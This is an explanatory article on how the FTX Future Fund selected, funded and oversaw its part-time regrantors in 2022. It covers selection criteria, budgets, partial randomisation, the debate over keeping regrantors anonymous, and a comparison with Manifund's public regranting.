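# How the FTX Future Fund chose and managed its regrantors in 2022

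## What a regrantor was and how the programme was set up

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and the rest mainly from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who held senior posts at FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research. When it launched in late February 2022, the Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion. Its interests included the safe development of artificial intelligence, catastrophic biological risks, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most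 good. The team was very small for sums of this size. Nick Beckstead, whose career the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* page outlines, had come from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in November 2021 to run the foundation. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan worked with him, and Avital Balwit joined by the end of June. The launch announcement also listed the philosopher William MacAskill as a team member, though in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) MacAskill described himself as an unpaid, part-time adviser on strategy and hiring.

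The Fund had no programme officers, the specialists who find and assess grants in a single field at many large foundations. It proposed instead to test four ways of giving money away: an open call for applications, a regranting programme, large prizes, and the active recruitment of founders for projects it wanted to see. By June 2022 it had mainly tested the first two, and the open call had already closed. The regranting programme gave people outside the Fund part of the job of finding grants and much of the judgement about which ones to make.

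### What the role involved

*The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, February 2022) described regrantors as "independent part-time grantmakers" who would each receive a discretionary budget and have about six months to spend it. "Grantmaker" slightly overstates their power, because regrantors recommended grants, which the Fund approved and paid directly. A regrantor's discretionary budget was in effect a limit on the total they could recommend.

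Unlike an ordinary referral, a regrantor's recommendation was presumed to merit funding. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the Fund would "presumptively approve" recommendations once it had screened them for risks and other problems. The regrantor had to think of the idea, talk to the potential grantee and decide whether the project deserved money. The Fund's staff then screened the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal fit, and arranged the payment if they approved it. Beyond that, the Fund offered regrantors very little except some written guidance.

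In one case, a regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund Leach to work on biosecurity policy full time. The Fund approved the recommendation within 24 hours. Leach turned down a pending offer from a law firm for a $175,000 grant to research and write at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The Fund chose this success for its own update, but it fairly illustrates the designers' hope that someone outside the Fund would notice a person its staff had never heard of and act before the opportunity closed.

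Regrantors were not employees of the Fund or the FTX Foundation and had no authority to speak for either. A regrantor's support for a project did not commit the Fund to paying for it. The Fund warned that it was less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already routinely supported, because it mainly wanted new projects, new people and untried approaches. It suggested, for example, that a regrantor might announce a big prize for solving a specific problem in their own field.

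Regrantors' pay depended on the volume and quality of their grantmaking. By June, it also depended partly on whether the Fund itself later chose to finance the projects they had seeded. Paying by volume alone would have rewarded regrantors for recommending as much as they could. Tying pay to later funding gave them some reason to care how a project would look to the Fund's staff a year later.

### Recommenders, staff and applicants

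Grant recommenders had a more limited role than regrantors. They proposed grants through a streamlined form and the Fund gave their proposals some deference, but they had no discretionary budget. The Fund created the role because it wanted to try more than one version of the programme. Its June update puts the number of recommenders at more than 50 in one passage and more than 60 in another. Separately, any member of the public could suggest a grant through the Fund's "recommend a grant" form, which the Fund found less useful than it had hoped and discontinued.

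The Fund's staff could also originate grants, and these went through a fuller review. *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, May 2022) describes the usual process: a staff member or regrantor recommended a grant, a staff member checked it for red flags, technical experts reviewed it where relevant, a second staff member endorsed it, and someone else gave independent final approval. For regrantors' proposals, the review focused on avoiding harm, with optional suggestions for improving the grant. Regrantors therefore mostly had to avoid giving reviewers a reason to refuse, whereas staff had to persuade colleagues that a project was good.

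Unlike regrantors, applicants to the open call asked for money for their own projects. Applications opened on 28 February and closed three weeks later. According to Beckstead, two people reviewed every application, and at least two further experts in the relevant field looked at most of those the Fund eventually financed. The Fund received over 1,700 applications and funded 4% of them.

A project could appear in more than one stream. The June update lists Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction-market platform, both among the interesting proposals from the open call and among the largest regrants, with an investment of $1 million.

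### Why the Fund gave budgets to outsiders

The main argument for regranting is that a hundred people, each with money to direct, should find far more promising people and projects than four or five staff members can. A small staff learns about projects through its own contacts and through applications, so it will miss promising students, and researchers who have a good idea but no plan to start an organisation. Someone who works in the same field or moves in the same circles may already know these people and be able to judge them easily.

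The Fund also used regrantors because it wanted to give away at least $100 million in a year and staff time was scarcer than money. Beckstead explained in May that a team of that size could meet its targets because it relied on many regrantors and more than a dozen outside advisers. If regranting worked, the Fund could expand it without hiring proportionally more staff. The programme's founders also hoped that it would reveal who had a talent for grantmaking, and that a wider set of funders would catch what the staff overlooked.

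By June the Future Fund judged that it would not by default have known about most of the projects that regrantors had brought in. It also estimated that it would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by dollar value, without giving the regrantor any special deference. This suggests that the programme was more useful for finding projects than for overruling the staff's judgement. Both figures are the Fund's own assessments, made only a few months into the programme, and they do not establish whether the projects succeeded.

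The Fund had hoped that its open call would draw in sympathetic founders from outside its usual networks, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk. Few of them applied, and most of the applications that interested the staff came from people who already worked in the Fund's areas of interest or belonged to the effective altruism community. This may favour regranting, where someone goes out and looks for projects, but it is limited evidence about open calls in general. A reader with the username Locke_USA objected, in a comment below the update, that three weeks was very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable idea.

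Beckstead and colleagues summarised the basic idea of regranting as the belief that many people who "share our values" might know of good projects that the Fund did not. But people who share a funder's values may well share some of its blind spots. The early figures are consistent with this worry. Artificial intelligence and effective altruism accounted for 101 of the first 168 regrants, or 60%, against 25 of the 69 open-call grants, or 36%. Regrantors could still find projects in these familiar fields that the Fund did not know about, and many of the regrants in artificial intelligence were small sums for students.

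### An experiment with a time limit

The Fund called regranting an experiment because it did not know whether the model would work and wanted to find out quickly. Its primary goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests" of ways of giving that it could later scale up. It wanted bold tests because failure would be harder to excuse in a large trial. If a programme on this scale failed, the staff would have good grounds to try something entirely different, and they expected to lean towards projects the Fund led itself if the decentralised approaches all disappointed.

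The programme was an experiment in the everyday sense of a trial with an end date. The Fund assigned some places partly at random, which Beckstead presented as a way to make selection fairer and lower the stakes of being left out. Parker Whitfill, another commenter on the June update, pointed out that the Fund could also use the randomness to learn which features of a grantmaker lead to better grants, if somebody assessed the results a few years later. The update itself gave a more informal assessment, listing the outcomes the Fund had hoped for and the staff's impression of how each was going.

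The core design dated from early January 2022. According to Beckstead, much of the work over the next three months was talking to people the programme might affect and adjusting it to reduce the risks. In late February the Fund announced the programme publicly and began a pilot with about twenty regrantors. In early April it expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors, and the six-month trial ran from then. The Fund gave the trial's end date as the end of September in one place and as October in others. The staff intended to review the quality of the grants after the trial and decide what to change. In June they guessed that the programme should probably continue in some form. It ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the Fund's team resigned that month.

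### Budgets and the three funding streams

The Fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial. In the February announcement, typical budgets ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By June the lower end had dropped to $100,000, with more regrantors near the bottom of the range than near the top. Dividing the pool by the number of regrantors gives very roughly $1 million each, because the Fund published both numbers only as minimums and the pool also covered grant recommenders. If most budgets were small, a minority of regrantors probably controlled a large part of the money.

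The Fund also gave more money to regrantors whose work it wanted to continue. By mid-June, some very active regrantors had spent their whole budget and received a new one, while more than half of all regrantors had not yet made a grant. The largest regrant the Fund reported, $5 million to Ought for its research assistant Elicit, was at or above the top of the stated range for one person's budget. The Fund did not explain in its update whether several regrantors had combined their budgets or one had an unusually large budget.

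By the same date the Fund had made 262 grants and investments across all its streams, worth about $132 million. These are the Fund's own figures, and the averages below are calculated from them.

| Stream | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | about $185,000 | 110 | 47 | 11 |
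| Open call | 69 | about $26M or $27M | about $385,000 | 6 | 49 | 14 |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | about $2.9M | 3 | 6 | 16 |

(The update gives the open-call total as $26 million in its summary and $27 million in its detailed section.)

Regrantors made nearly two thirds of the grants but directed less than a quarter of the money. Staff-led grants were few and large, and included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Although regranting was the Fund's most distinctive programme, more than half of the money went to projects that its own staff had chosen. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more made up about $23 million of the $31 million that regrantors directed. More than twenty others, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, were for university students to spend the summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

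Regranting excited the staff more than any other model they had tried. They estimated that it took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call had, and they expected the gap to widen because much of the time spent on regranting had gone into setting it up. The estimate covers only the staff's own hours. The update also claimed that the Fund's other activities produced more than twice as much value per unit of time as the open call, and Dominik Peters asked below it whether that figure included regrantors' time. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be hard either way, since an open call presumably takes much more time from the people seeking grants.

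## How regrantors were selected

People could become regrantors only by invitation from the Fund, though they came to its attention in different ways. When Aschenbrenner and Beckstead announced the programme on 28 February 2022, the Fund had already invited a first group of 21 people to test it. Outsiders could not apply to join this group because the Fund had not yet opened a public process.

The second round, planned for about a month later, was more open. Some of the new regrantors would come from the Fund's existing networks, but anyone could refer a candidate. People could also put themselves forward by first recommending at least one grant through the Fund's public form and then filling in a short expression of interest. The recommendation let staff see what kind of project a candidate noticed before giving them any money to direct.

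Candidates had about five weeks to apply. Aschenbrenner told one commenter that the Fund was reviewing names on a rolling basis and hoped to invite more people by the end of March or so. Another commenter, A_donor, already funded AI alignment work from a private pool of cryptocurrency but did not feel ready to direct $250,000 a year, and wondered whether to wait. Aschenbrenner replied that A_donor was welcome to apply now. The Fund seems to have been slower to tell applicants the outcome. On 20 April, around two weeks after the programme expanded, Charlie Goldsmith asked below *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) when regrantor applicants would hear, and nobody replied in the thread.

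The two-step route ended once the Fund dropped its public grant form. The Fund did not report in its announcement or June update how many people had applied to be regrantors, what share it accepted, or how many came by each route. The public process may have supplied half the regrantors or only a handful. If it was a handful, the staff mostly chose people they already knew or whom their contacts had recommended.

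### How many people the Fund selected

By February the Fund had invited 21 people to the first cohort, but in June Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the pilot had started with 20. One person may have declined, or the staff may have rounded. The staff also gave two figures for the number of grant recommenders, but both are minimums, so both can be true.

People also used the titles loosely, so someone who called themselves a regrantor may have been a grant recommender. Greg Colbourn, commenting in November 2022 on *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (Deogin, 2022), wrote "I was a regranter" but explained that the role came with no budget, only the ability to recommend grants, which made Colbourn a grant recommender in the Fund's terms.

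If the pilot members stayed on, the fund had to add roughly 80 regrantors and at least 50 recommenders by early April to bring the total number of regrantors above 100. Its staff were also reviewing open-call applications during those weeks, so they are unlikely to have spent long on any candidate they did not already know.

### What the Fund looked for

The Fund wanted people with great grant ideas that it was likely to miss. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead listed five qualities they expected excellent regrantors to have.

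Expertise was the easiest of these to check from outside, because a candidate's publications, jobs and qualifications would show whether they knew something about the Fund's areas of interest or its list of project ideas. But those areas ranged from artificial intelligence to economic growth and space governance, so the requirement cannot have ruled out many serious candidates.

Good judgement about people and projects was much harder to assess. A record of past grants would have been the best evidence, but many of the people the Fund hoped to recruit had none. The staff had to rely on the sample recommendation, if there was one, and on reputation or personal acquaintance. An outsider who read the same file might reasonably have judged the candidate differently.

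The Fund also wanted regrantors to make use of diverse networks, and Aschenbrenner told A_donor that having one was part of what made a regrantor effective. The most important consideration was whether a candidate knew promising people whom the Fund did not. Outsiders could see where a candidate worked or lived, but only the staff could guess whether the candidate knew such people. This aim was in tension with recruiting from existing networks, because the staff could best assess the judgement of people they knew well, and those people's contacts were the most likely to overlap with their own.

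Manifund, a later programme that credited the Future Fund with pioneering regranting, faced the same difficulty when it launched and published the names of its 14 regrantors. A commenter called Gideon objected that the group appeared to include nobody from Africa or Latin America, and argued that regrantors with similar contacts would find similar projects. One of the regrantors replied that they lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what they chose to fund. Manifund's organisers still accepted that their first cohort leaned heavily towards the San Francisco Bay Area.

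Even a wide network may lead to few grants. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor who had previously run a selective fellowship writes that they expected to do well by asking many people for recommendations and choosing among them. This led to only one grant, though the regrantor thought the approach might still work in future. One person's experience is weak evidence about a hundred others, but it suggests that the Fund could have judged a candidate's network correctly and still overestimated how many grants it would lead to.

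The fourth quality was initiative. The Fund thought that the best grants would require regrantors to help start projects or find new people, so it wanted proactive candidates with some entrepreneurial drive. Having founded an organisation or run a programme was evidence of initiative, but the Fund still had to predict whether a candidate would show the same energy in a part-time role.

Finally, the Fund hoped that regrantors would experiment, and so teach it about unfamiliar fields and new ways of making grants. Staff had to rely almost entirely on their own judgement here, since they were predicting what people would do once they had a budget. The Fund separately asked regrantors to communicate professionally, treat grantees well and consider how their money would affect the communities it went into, but these requests seem more like rules of conduct than selection criteria.

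The Fund also wanted regrantors who shared its values, an important requirement missing from this list. The Fund presumably tested for this when it chose them, but it did not explain how.

### A preference for people without money to give

The Fund also leaned towards people who did not already have easy access to funds and those who might learn something valuable from the role. Someone who works at a large grantmaker can probably find money for a good project anyway, so giving them a budget adds less. Austin Chen of Manifund later gave the same reason for sometimes favouring regrantors without much grantmaking experience.

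Aschenbrenner and Beckstead wrote that the list would not be just a "who's who" of effective altruism, and that they expected many of the effective altruists they most admired to receive no budget. They thereby let well-known people know in advance that being left out was no insult. This approach may also have guarded against a bias towards prominent people. A commenter with the username MatthiasSa warned that, in the open call, a few people judging many brief proposals quickly might favour eminent applicants and elite institutions.

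The Fund did not publish its regrantors' names, so it is hard to establish whether it kept to this preference. Manifund published its list, and an anonymous commenter there soon asked why a $50,000 budget had gone to someone married to one of Manifund's founders. Chen defended the choice, explaining that she was building the site and needed to use it as a regrantor would. Outsiders could not question the Future Fund's individual choices in this way.

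### The partly random assignment

The Fund described the random element in selection in two slightly different ways in its June update. In one passage, Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they had partly randomised who took part in "the different programs", meaning the versions with and without a budget. In another, they referred to randomising participation in "the program", which could mean that chance also decided whether some people got in at all. They did not give the odds, the number of places involved, or how they had drawn up the pool. Most likely the staff first identified people they considered good enough and then drew lots among some of them, but this is a guess.

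The Fund had worried about "interpersonal drama" over who received a place and how large their budget was, but by June it judged that things had gone better than expected. It gave some of the credit to the randomisation and some to careful guidance for regrantors on how to communicate. Randomisation is a sensible way to reduce resentment, since losing a draw is easier to accept than being rejected for poor judgement. But it helps only those who know there was a draw, and the February announcement did not mention one. People who hoped for grants from the Fund also had good reason to keep any resentment to themselves. The staff's impression may be right, but they could not tell from it how much was due to the draw, the guidance, or the fact that regrantors' names were not public.

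Parker Whitfill's proposal to learn from the randomness drew on a method from applied economics that relies on courts assigning cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges receive, on average, the same mix of defendants, so a researcher can attribute later differences between their defendants to the judges. The Fund might similarly learn whether, for example, grantmakers who favour larger sums make better grants.

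The court design would need some adjustment because regrantors found their own projects, so a bold regrantor and a cautious one would have been looking at different opportunities from the start. Assigning budgets randomly would allow a different comparison, between people who received a budget and similar people who received only the recommendation form. This would show what the budget itself added, and perhaps for which kinds of people it added most. To copy the court design, the Fund would have had to randomly assign proposals from a shared pool to regrantors. It considered relying more on regrantors to review applications in any future open call, which would have been a natural place to try this.

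For either version to work, the Fund would have needed to record:

- everyone in the pool before the draw, with their chances of each role and the role they received;
- which places the staff had filled by choice, so that nobody mixed them up with the random ones;
- each person's relevant traits, such as experience or appetite for risk, measured before they made any grants;
- every proposal they submitted, including those the Fund rejected, and what later became of the projects.

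Whitfill added that the eventual assessment would have to cover unfunded proposals as well as funded ones, and that the assessors should ideally not know who had recommended what. The Fund did not say in its update whether it was keeping such records, and its team resigned less than five months after Whitfill's comment. Even with perfect records, the sample would have been small because chance decided only some of the places, and a few very large grants could have hidden any difference between the groups.

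### Who went on to make grants

By mid-June, about ten weeks after the April expansion, more than half of regrantors had yet to make a grant, while a few were already on a second budget. If there were around 100 regrantors, fewer than 50 made the 168 regrants, an average of more than three each. The average may be lower, because the Fund did not say whether the total included grants proposed by recommenders. Colbourn alone had 11 of 21 recommendations approved by November.

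The Fund had asked for proactive people, but most of the regrantors it chose had not yet made a grant. Some of them may have been the wrong choice. But making no grant can also be a sign of good judgement, if a regrantor looked at several projects and found none worth funding.

The regrantors had also had little time, since they worked part-time and ten weeks was only about two fifths of the trial. Manifund had a similar start. Ozzie Gooen, who had seen the Future Fund's programme, warned that Manifund's regrantors might not spend much of their money because good applicants are hard to find. Chen replied, a few weeks after Manifund had issued budgets, that this was already one of the team's main concerns. Chen hoped that a public launch would bring in applications, which the Future Fund's unnamed regrantors mostly lacked.

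Some regrantors may have held back because they feared the staff would reject their proposals. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Deogin's post, recalled a regrantor who seemed stressed about this and was mainly looking for grants that the staff would approve. This is one person's impression of one regrantor, but someone with that worry would probably propose fewer and safer grants.

The Fund thought the variation "perhaps unsurprising". It had hoped to discover who was good at making grants, and one way to do so is to let many people try and then give more money to those who do it well. When a regrantor left a budget unspent, the Fund lost little beyond the time spent choosing and briefing them. The inactive half also did not slow spending much, since regrantors had directed up to 31% of the pool in roughly 40% of the trial. On this view, the February criteria only had to produce a reasonable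 set of candidates, and the main selection came later, based on how they used their budgets.

The Fund did not publish regrantors' activity by cohort or by how they were recruited, which would help to separate these explanations. Lack of time would look like the main cause if most of the pilot group had made grants and most of the April group had not. If people who came through the public form had been much more active than those the staff already knew, the problem would be how the Fund used its own networks. The Fund also counted inactive regrantors when more than half of the trial remained.

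## Why the names were withheld, and who has been identified

The Future Fund stated its policy on naming regrantors in a single reply to a reader. On 1 March 2022, the day after the programme launched, Brian Tan asked whether and when the Fund would name its first cohort. Aschenbrenner answered three days later that the Fund was "not planning to publish the list of regrantors for now", and gave no reason. The Fund had still not published a list when it reported on the programme in June.

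### An unpublished list and a secret role

The Fund declined to publish a list of regrantors, but it did not forbid them to reveal themselves in either its February announcement or its June update. The job would have been very hard to do in secret, since the Fund expected regrantors to handle all the necessary communication with grantees. One regrantor, for example, contacted Charlie Guthmann, who came away with the impression that the regrantor was stressed about getting approvals.

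The closest thing to a published rule is a passing remark by Beckstead and colleagues that they had given regrantors "careful communication guidance" to avoid quarrels over places and budgets. They did not publish the guidance, which may have asked regrantors not to advertise the role, or only to be tactful about it.

This left people seeking funding unsure whether to approach regrantors. In October 2022, Carson Jones commented on the February announcement to ask whether it was appropriate for applicants to seek them out, and guessed that it was not because there was no list of regrantors. Nobody replied in the thread.

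The Fund was more open about grants than about the people who recommended them. By the end of June it had published separate web pages for its public grants and regrants. When it described Braden Leach's case, it gave his name, his law school, his new employer and the sum, but did not name the regrantor who had found him.

Even the Fund's list of grants showed only a subset of regrants, as David Mears noted in a comment on Deogin's post. Gideon Futerman, who wrote that post, had received a grant for a project on solar geoengineering and global catastrophic risk, which the Fund chose not to list. Futerman believed the grant had come directly from the Fund, but did not know whether a regrantor had made the referral when another commenter asked. Some grantees may therefore have been unaware that a regrantor was involved in their grant.

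Other funders in effective altruism also kept some grants private. In the same thread, Oliver Habryka guessed, based on his past work at the grantmaker EA Funds, that about 20% of EA Funds' funding was given privately, mostly to individuals who strongly preferred it. That is a reason to protect the privacy of grant recipients, but it does not obviously apply to regrantors, who decide where the money goes.

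### The arguments of July 2022

Readers of the June update speculated about the Fund's reasons for withholding the names. On 3 July a commenter, quinn, asked for a list of regrantors by problem area, to email all those interested in, for example, institutions that help society reason better. Nobody who answered spoke for the Fund, so their arguments are plausible reasons for the policy but not necessarily the staff's.

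Jeff Kaufman expected that people seeking grants would overwhelm regrantors whose names were public. He also thought this would defeat the purpose of regranting, which was to let people act on local knowledge rather than to deputise extra grantmakers. Quinn replied that emails written to the standard recommended by the startup accelerator Y Combinator would not frustrate anyone, but accepted that nobody could vet the senders in advance. Even well-written emails would still be hard to handle in large numbers. A large majority of the open call's applications were not very focused on the Fund's goals, and a part-time regrantor had no staff to sort through a similar volume.

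Ryan Carey raised a more serious worry, that a public list would make the system easy to game and vulnerable to single regrantors funding harmful projects. The second problem is an example of the unilateralist's curse, where a harmful action that many people could each take independently happens as soon as the most optimistic of them goes ahead.

A list of regrantors makes it easy for an applicant to keep asking until somebody agrees. Suppose, for illustration, that each regrantor has a 2% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, an applicant who knows five regrantors has roughly a 10% chance of finding a supporter, while one who can write to a hundred has about an 87% chance. People with similar views tend to make similar mistakes, which would lower the second figure, but asking more regrantors would still improve the applicant's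 chances.

The Fund's veto weakens this argument considerably. Greg Colbourn commented on Deogin's post that regrantors could influence how the money was spent but didn't control it, because the staff could refuse any grant. Carey's scenario therefore also requires the staff to miss the harm, which is possible in a very small team that deferred to regrantors on the merits of grants. Withholding names also doesn't stop regrantors from proposing harmful projects they thought of themselves, and it removes one deterrent, the prospect of being publicly associated with the result.

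A commenter called Gavin added that applicants could read a regrantor's whole blog and design a project the regrantor was bound to like. Withholding the names stopped strangers from doing this, but not the regrantor's friends.

Gavin was more concerned about how publicity would affect regrantors' lives. Every new acquaintance might seem to be after money, which would be especially tiring in effective altruism, where colleagues are often friends. A former grantmaker had told Gavin that they quit partly because of the flattery. Gavin would probably have turned down a public role.

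Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch, shared the fear but was not sure that money was clearly worse than other things people want from each other, such as jobs, advice or prestige. Gavin guessed that it was worse, because listening to applicants is explicitly part of a grantmaker's job, whereas few people's jobs require them to consider requests for introductions. This seems right, but it is a better argument for letting regrantors choose whether to be named than for withholding every name.

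Gavin also listed nepotism, too little accountability, and a mostly zero-sum competition to get close to funders in the San Francisco Bay Area as risks of privacy, but judged them smaller than the risks of publicity. Keeping names private arguably makes that competition worse, because knowing the right people becomes the main way to find a regrantor.

Outsiders could not tell whether a grant had gone to a regrantor's friend, so they had to trust the staff to check for nepotism. A_donor, the private funder of AI alignment work, had suggested in a comment on the February announcement that regrantors should stake their reputations on grants to people they knew. That would only work if other people could see who had made the grant.

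The commenter aogara wondered about a middle ground with some publicity, but later edited the comment to say that the Fund's policy seemed reasonable, partly because the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker unconnected to FTX that took applications from the public, already supported similar people. Gavin proposed a compromise in which a regrantor would publish an anonymous post describing what they wanted to fund, with an application form attached. Strangers could then apply without knowing whom to flatter, though they still couldn't hold the regrantor to account.

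### Whether the open call balanced private regranting

Gavin argued for privacy, but wrote that private regrantors had previously been "balanced out by the open call channel" and that it would be good to hear how the Fund now meant to reach new or peripheral applicants.

The balance was weaker than this suggests. The open call had closed before the Fund expanded the programme beyond its pilot group, so most regrantors never worked alongside an open call. Minh Nguyen, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter and had connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, wrote below the June update that they first heard of the Fund through a chance retweet in mid-April, by which time the deadline had passed.

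The Fund did not plan another call for applications in the next few months, and it had discontinued its public forms for recommending a grant and for expressing interest. By July, someone with no connection to the Fund had no advertised way to apply and no list of regrantors to approach.

Zhang encouraged people in this position to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had more capacity to assess them than many individual regrantors did. This was useful advice, but it relied on another funder to provide the access that the Future Fund had stopped offering. Unlike Kaufman's and Carey's arguments against a public list, Gavin's judgement that the downsides of privacy were small depends at least partly on the open call. The call had been closed for more than three months when Gavin made that judgement.

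### Who has been identified

Among the people identified as regrantors, the evidence is strongest for Zhang. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market platform Manifold Markets, has written that Zhang revealed the role in March 2022 when offering to lead an investment in the company. Zhang had earlier reviewed an application from Manifold to the Long-Term Future Fund, which Chen carefully distinguishes from the FTX Future Fund.

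In 2026, Manifund, which Chen helped found, also mentioned Zhang's "early grant to Manifold Markets". The two accounts are not independent, since both come from Chen. But Chen was a recipient of the investment and would know who offered it.

If the month is right, Zhang was probably in the pilot group. He did not mention being a regrantor in his comments in the July debate. Regrantors may have been expected to be discreet, but he could just as easily have chosen not to mention it.

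Colbourn is the other person with a good claim to have taken part in the programme. He says he was a grant recommender without a budget. One regrantor out of more than a hundred is too few to show what sort of people the Fund chose.

The evidence for other names is much weaker. Some web pages that compile information about the programme list Aschenbrenner or Nuño Sempere among the Future Fund's regrantors. Aschenbrenner was on the Fund's staff and helped run the programme. The confusion may come from Manifund, which describes Aschenbrenner as one of its own past regrantors and includes Sempere in *Where regrantors give*, a public record of its grants. Directing money for Manifund is not evidence that either of them did so for the Future Fund.

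The grants are also an unreliable way to identify regrantors. A regrant to a forecasting project might have come from a forecaster, or just as well from an economist who had recently read about the project.

### What the grants show about regrantors' networks

Without names, the best available evidence about regrantors' networks is the breakdown of their grants by subject. Beckstead and colleagues published these figures for mid-June 2022, using the Fund's own categories:

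| Area | Regrants | Value | Open-call grants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 60 | $11M | 15 | $5M |
| Effective altruism | 41 | $7M | 10 | $3M |
| Epistemic institutions | 12 | $4M | 9 | $3M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 | $1M | 16 | $12M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 10 | $3M | 5 | $2M |
| Values and reflective processes | 7 | $1M | 3 | under $1M |
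| Economic growth | 5 | $5M | 1 | under $1M |
| Space governance | 5 | under $1M | 2 | under $1M |
| Great power relations | 3 | under $1M | 3 | $1M |
| Research that can help the Fund improve | 2 | under $1M | 1 | under $1M |
| Other | 12 | under $1M | 4 | $1M |

Artificial intelligence and effective altruism received 60% of regrants by number and 58% of the regranted money, but only about 30% of the open-call money. The largest difference was in biorisk, which received 44% of the open-call money and about 3% of the regranted money. Regrantors may have known fewer people in biology, or biosecurity projects may have needed larger sums than most regrantors had.

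The totals by subject show where the money went, but they don't show whether regrantors knew the people they funded. The AI figure would be the same whether all the grants went to regrantors' friends or none did. It also includes many small grants to students, and a handful of regrantors who worked with students could have made most of them. The totals reflect which projects regrantors thought worth proposing and which ones the staff approved, as well as whom the regrantors knew.

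Some regrants do not seem to have depended on the regrantor already knowing the grantee. The regrantor who funded Leach came across Leach's paper first, and did not need to move in the same social circles. Another regrant paid $150,000 towards a memoir by Moncef Slaoui, who had worked on Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme. A further $100,000 paid for prizes in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, and the regrantor could not have known in advance who would win. However, the Fund chose these examples, and dozens of other regrants may have begun with a conversation between friends. Finding out would require the name of the regrantor behind each grant and some account of how they had met the grantee.

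### Manifund's public regrantors

Manifund adopted the model in 2023 but, unlike the Future Fund, it names its regrantors. It publishes who made each grant, who received it, the amount and the regrantor's reasons, so that other people can comment and regrantors can build a track record. Chen estimated a roughly 30% chance that Manifund would change this policy within a year, but it was still in place three years later.

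Manifund hoped its public launch would bring in more applications, rather than fearing the flood Kaufman described. But its first 14 regrantors had about $2 million in total, compared with more than $100 million at the Future Fund. A public list of Future Fund regrantors, who had up to a few million dollars each, would have attracted far more attention and probably more skilled flattery.

Gavin had worried about flattery, but publicity could also expose regrantors to personal criticism, even at this scale. The dispute over the budget of Chen's wife, Rachel Weinberg, extended to her age, education and work history. Weinberg replied that the arrangement had made her uncomfortable too and that she had not wanted the budget at first. One reader thought the average person would have found the anonymous critic's comments incredibly hurtful.

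Grantees also gave up some privacy. One commenter pointed out that an online search would expose an applicant with an unusual name far more than one named John Smith. Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders, so its openness depended partly on less open funders being available.

In return, outsiders can judge from Manifund's public records how far regrantors' choices and connections overlap, which they could not do at the Future Fund. By mid-2026, Manifund had recorded 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. Five regrantors had together given $365,000 to Forethought, a research group, making it the most heavily funded project of the 2025 round. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, she said in her public note that her employer had been working with Lightcone.

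People willing to be publicly named as regrantors have not been hard to find. Manifund announced ten for 2025, including staff of Google DeepMind and the AI evaluation group METR, and 13 people gave away $2 million that year. This group excludes people who would only serve privately, so it does not show how many of the Future Fund's regrantors would have refused a public role. Manifund's record is also weak evidence about Carey's worry, because its average grant has been about $15,000, compared with about $185,000 for the Future Fund's regrants.

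Manifund argues that publishing the reasons for grants also helps grantees. It thinks early comments by two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped the AI safety organisation Timaeus raise more money elsewhere. Hubinger, Kidd and Weinberg were among the four regrantors who together gave Timaeus $143,000 in August 2023. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant. Manifund now considers this early support for Timaeus perhaps its greatest success.

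One success shared among four people is not enough to show whether Weinberg should have had a budget, and Manifund has an interest in telling the story while it raises money. Still, anyone who doubted her judgement in 2023 can now check her grants. Outsiders can see what happened to Leach, but they cannot credit or blame the regrantor who recommended him.

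## How the Fund checked and followed the grants

Outsiders rarely knew which regrantor had recommended a grant, so the Fund's own staff did almost all of the checking. They did most of it in the few days between receiving a recommendation and approving it.

### From recommendation to payment

Regrantors found a project, settled on an amount, and submitted a recommendation to the staff. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead expected regrantors to "ensure the quality of their own work", and the staff did not plan to repeat the assessment. Beckstead and colleagues wrote in June that they typically finished their review within 72 hours, and the Fund then paid for the projects they approved.

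The staff looked for:

- possible harm, including legal trouble and bad publicity;
- conflicts of interest between the regrantor and the grantee;
- bad effects on the surrounding community, such as getting in the way of other effective altruist funders;
- any mismatch with the Fund's charitable mission or tax-exempt status.

According to Beckstead, staff discussed the harder cases in dedicated Slack channels and usually found a way to make a good grant while reducing its risks. By May they had also become more careful about grants for building the effective altruism community because of feedback.

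Even if a recommendation passed all these checks, the Fund could reject it because it was reluctant to support the usual effective altruist organisations, although it did not ban grants to them. The Fund did not publish a list of these organisations, so regrantors had to guess which ones it meant unless the private guidance named them.

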